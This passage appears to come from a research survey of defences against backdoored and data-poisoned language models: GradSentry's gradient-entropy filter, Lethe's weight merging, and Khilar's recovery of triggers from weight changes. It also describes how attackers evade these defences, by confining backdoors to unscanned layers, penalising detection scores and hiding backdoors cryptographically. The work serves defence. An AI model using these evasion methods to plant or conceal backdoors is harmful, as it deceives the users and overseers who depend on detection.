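A defender can also remove suspicious examples before training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example by how widely its gradient spreads over different directions. They use the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and calculate its singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. If the k largest are σ₁ to σ_k, the normalised spectral entropy is

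H = −(Σ p_j log p_j) / log k, where p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + … + σ_k)

H is 0 if all the strength lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly. Four singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and an H of 0.51. Values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give an H of 0.99. A threshold of 0.75 would keep the first example and discard the second. GradSentry uses 16 singular values and places the threshold in the gap between the two groups of scores, or at a preset value if it finds no clear gap.

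The main tests fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and targeted success fell to zero. False positives varied more. The middle column below follows from the published detection scores, and the last comes from separate tests on data without any poison:

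| Dataset | Share of discarded examples that were clean | Clean examples discarded when none were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 42–46% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.2–0.4% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 0.6–0.8% | 0.1% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 0.6% |

GradSentry found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Two filters that group similar examples did much worse when most of the data was poisoned.

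Zhao, Xu and colleagues argue that a poisoned example has to preserve the ordinary task and also teach the response to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The length of the answer could be a simpler explanation. According to their own formula, the output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each predicted token:

G = Σ_t (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t holds the predicted probabilities, e_t marks the correct token and h_t is the model's internal representation. If the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer gives a single direction and an entropy of zero, while a longer answer can give many directions. All the attacks trained the model to produce the same invitation to click on a link, which is longer than a typical short answer, so the tests don't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of answer length. The filter might therefore miss a backdoor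 that replaces one short answer with another, or discard clean examples with long answers.

The choice of layer also matters. In one comparison, the gradients of the output layer gave almost perfect separation, with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 99.9%. No LoRA adapter scored above 66.6%, even with an ideal threshold. A defender who examined only the weights the user trains would therefore lose much of this signal.

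Zhao, Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that mixes ordinary content into the poisoned examples to lower their entropy. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but the link remained in the answers. The team didn't test an attack that minimises the entropy directly.

### Diluting an installed backdoor

A defender can't change the gradients if another company has already trained the model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a user sends data to an untrusted company and receives a backdoored language model. The user trains a separate clean model on less than 10% of the original data and merges its weights with the suspect model's. Lethe also adds harmless explanations of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

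The simplest form of merging is a weighted average. If both models start from the same weights θ₀, their changes are Δ_s for the suspect model and Δ_c for the clean one, and the average is

θ₀ + (1−α)Δ_s + αΔ_c

When α is 0.5, the merged model keeps only half of every change in the suspect model, including the changes that implement the backdoor. Merging should therefore weaken even a backdoor that the attacker separated from the ordinary task, whereas clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor unchanged to first order if the two gradients are orthogonal. This is an inference from the algebra, and a strong backdoor may still work with those changes halved.

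Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1, against eight attacks. They report that it reduced targeted attack success by up to 98%, outperformed eight other defences, maintained performance on clean data and resisted attacks adapted to it. Because Lethe changes both the weights and the prompt, its overall results don't show how much the merging contributes.

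### Reading the trigger from the weight change

Khilar tries to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. For a matrix that changed by ΔW during fine-tuning, the method calculates

‖ΔW x_k‖

for every token k in the vocabulary, where x_k is the input that the token typically produces at that layer of the base model. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

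The raw values are misleading because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts each token's average across clean models and divides by the standard deviation. A token that scores 12, where clean models average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets a standardised score of 4. A token that scores 30, where they average 29 with a standard deviation of 2, gets only 0.5.

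In 14 ordinary backdoors across two small language models, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then tested attackers who kept the backdoor out of some of the scanned layers:

| Attacker | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also trains those layers on clean data afterwards | 10 of 12 |
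| Keeps the backdoor beyond all the scanned layers and disguises the gap | 0 of 16 |
| Penalises the detection score during training | 0 of 8 |

The eight models in the last row use only two trigger phrases, at four penalty strengths. Their backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't fall. In all eight, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one group of matrices. A defender could therefore examine several candidates instead of one, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

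The weight change marks the trigger but may not contain the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method may also work less well on models larger than the small ones tested. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

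### Where separated objectives may leave a trace

An attacker who separates the backdoor from the ordinary task has to store it in particular weights or features, and these may stand out. Some direct evidence for this is that Circuit Breakers and activation clustering both weakened ATAAT, an attack designed to keep the two gradients orthogonal. Khilar describes an earlier defence, Fine-mixing, that looks for words whose embeddings moved unusually far. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1, so concentrating a backdoor in one word's embedding can make it easy to find.

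The layer-freezing tests are also relevant because they confine the backdoor to some of the weights. In the third row of the table above, only clean data is used to update the early layers after the attacker has installed the backdoor. This partly resembles the separate adapters of Huang and colleagues. But the attacker was trying to hide from the scan, and Khilar didn't measure gradient conflict.

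It is only an inference that ATAAT's white-box attack leaves a visible trace in the weights. The attack changes only the dormant neurons' weights in the attacker's benign model, but a user who has only the public base model would see these changes mixed with those from ordinary fine-tuning, which may cover far more weights. Huang and colleagues merge their two adapters before release, so a user couldn't inspect them separately either. Khilar's method also ranks words, and there is no comparable vocabulary to search for a visual trigger.

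The defences need different kinds of access, and their tests leave the same gap:

| Defence | What the defender needs | Tests against attacks designed to reduce gradient conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient shaping | The training data and control of training | None |
| MuScleLoRA | The training data, control of training and 96 to 128 clean examples | None |
| GradSentry | The training data and a model to compute gradients | None |
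| Lethe | The suspect weights, a small clean dataset and control of the prompt | None against P-Trojan or ATAAT, which came later |
| Khilar's method | The suspect weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned models | None, although some attackers confined the backdoor to certain layers |

Only Khilar's method works entirely from weights, and even that requires trusted models for comparison.

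The one-step formula suggests that less conflict between the gradients would affect these defences differently. Gradient shaping would lose the opposing clean gradient that helps it stop a backdoor. MuScleLoRA's alignment should still block a backdoor whose gradient is orthogonal to the clean gradient when μ is zero, but not one whose gradient points in a similar direction. GradSentry scores each example separately, so changing the angle between the two average gradients would not necessarily change its result.

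A white-box attacker may also be able to avoid leaving a detectable trace. Khilar cites cryptographic results showing that, for certain kinds of network and under standard assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those results don't cover backdoors installed by training on poisoned data. Khilar also cites a paper arguing that if a model can learn a trigger from such data, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it.
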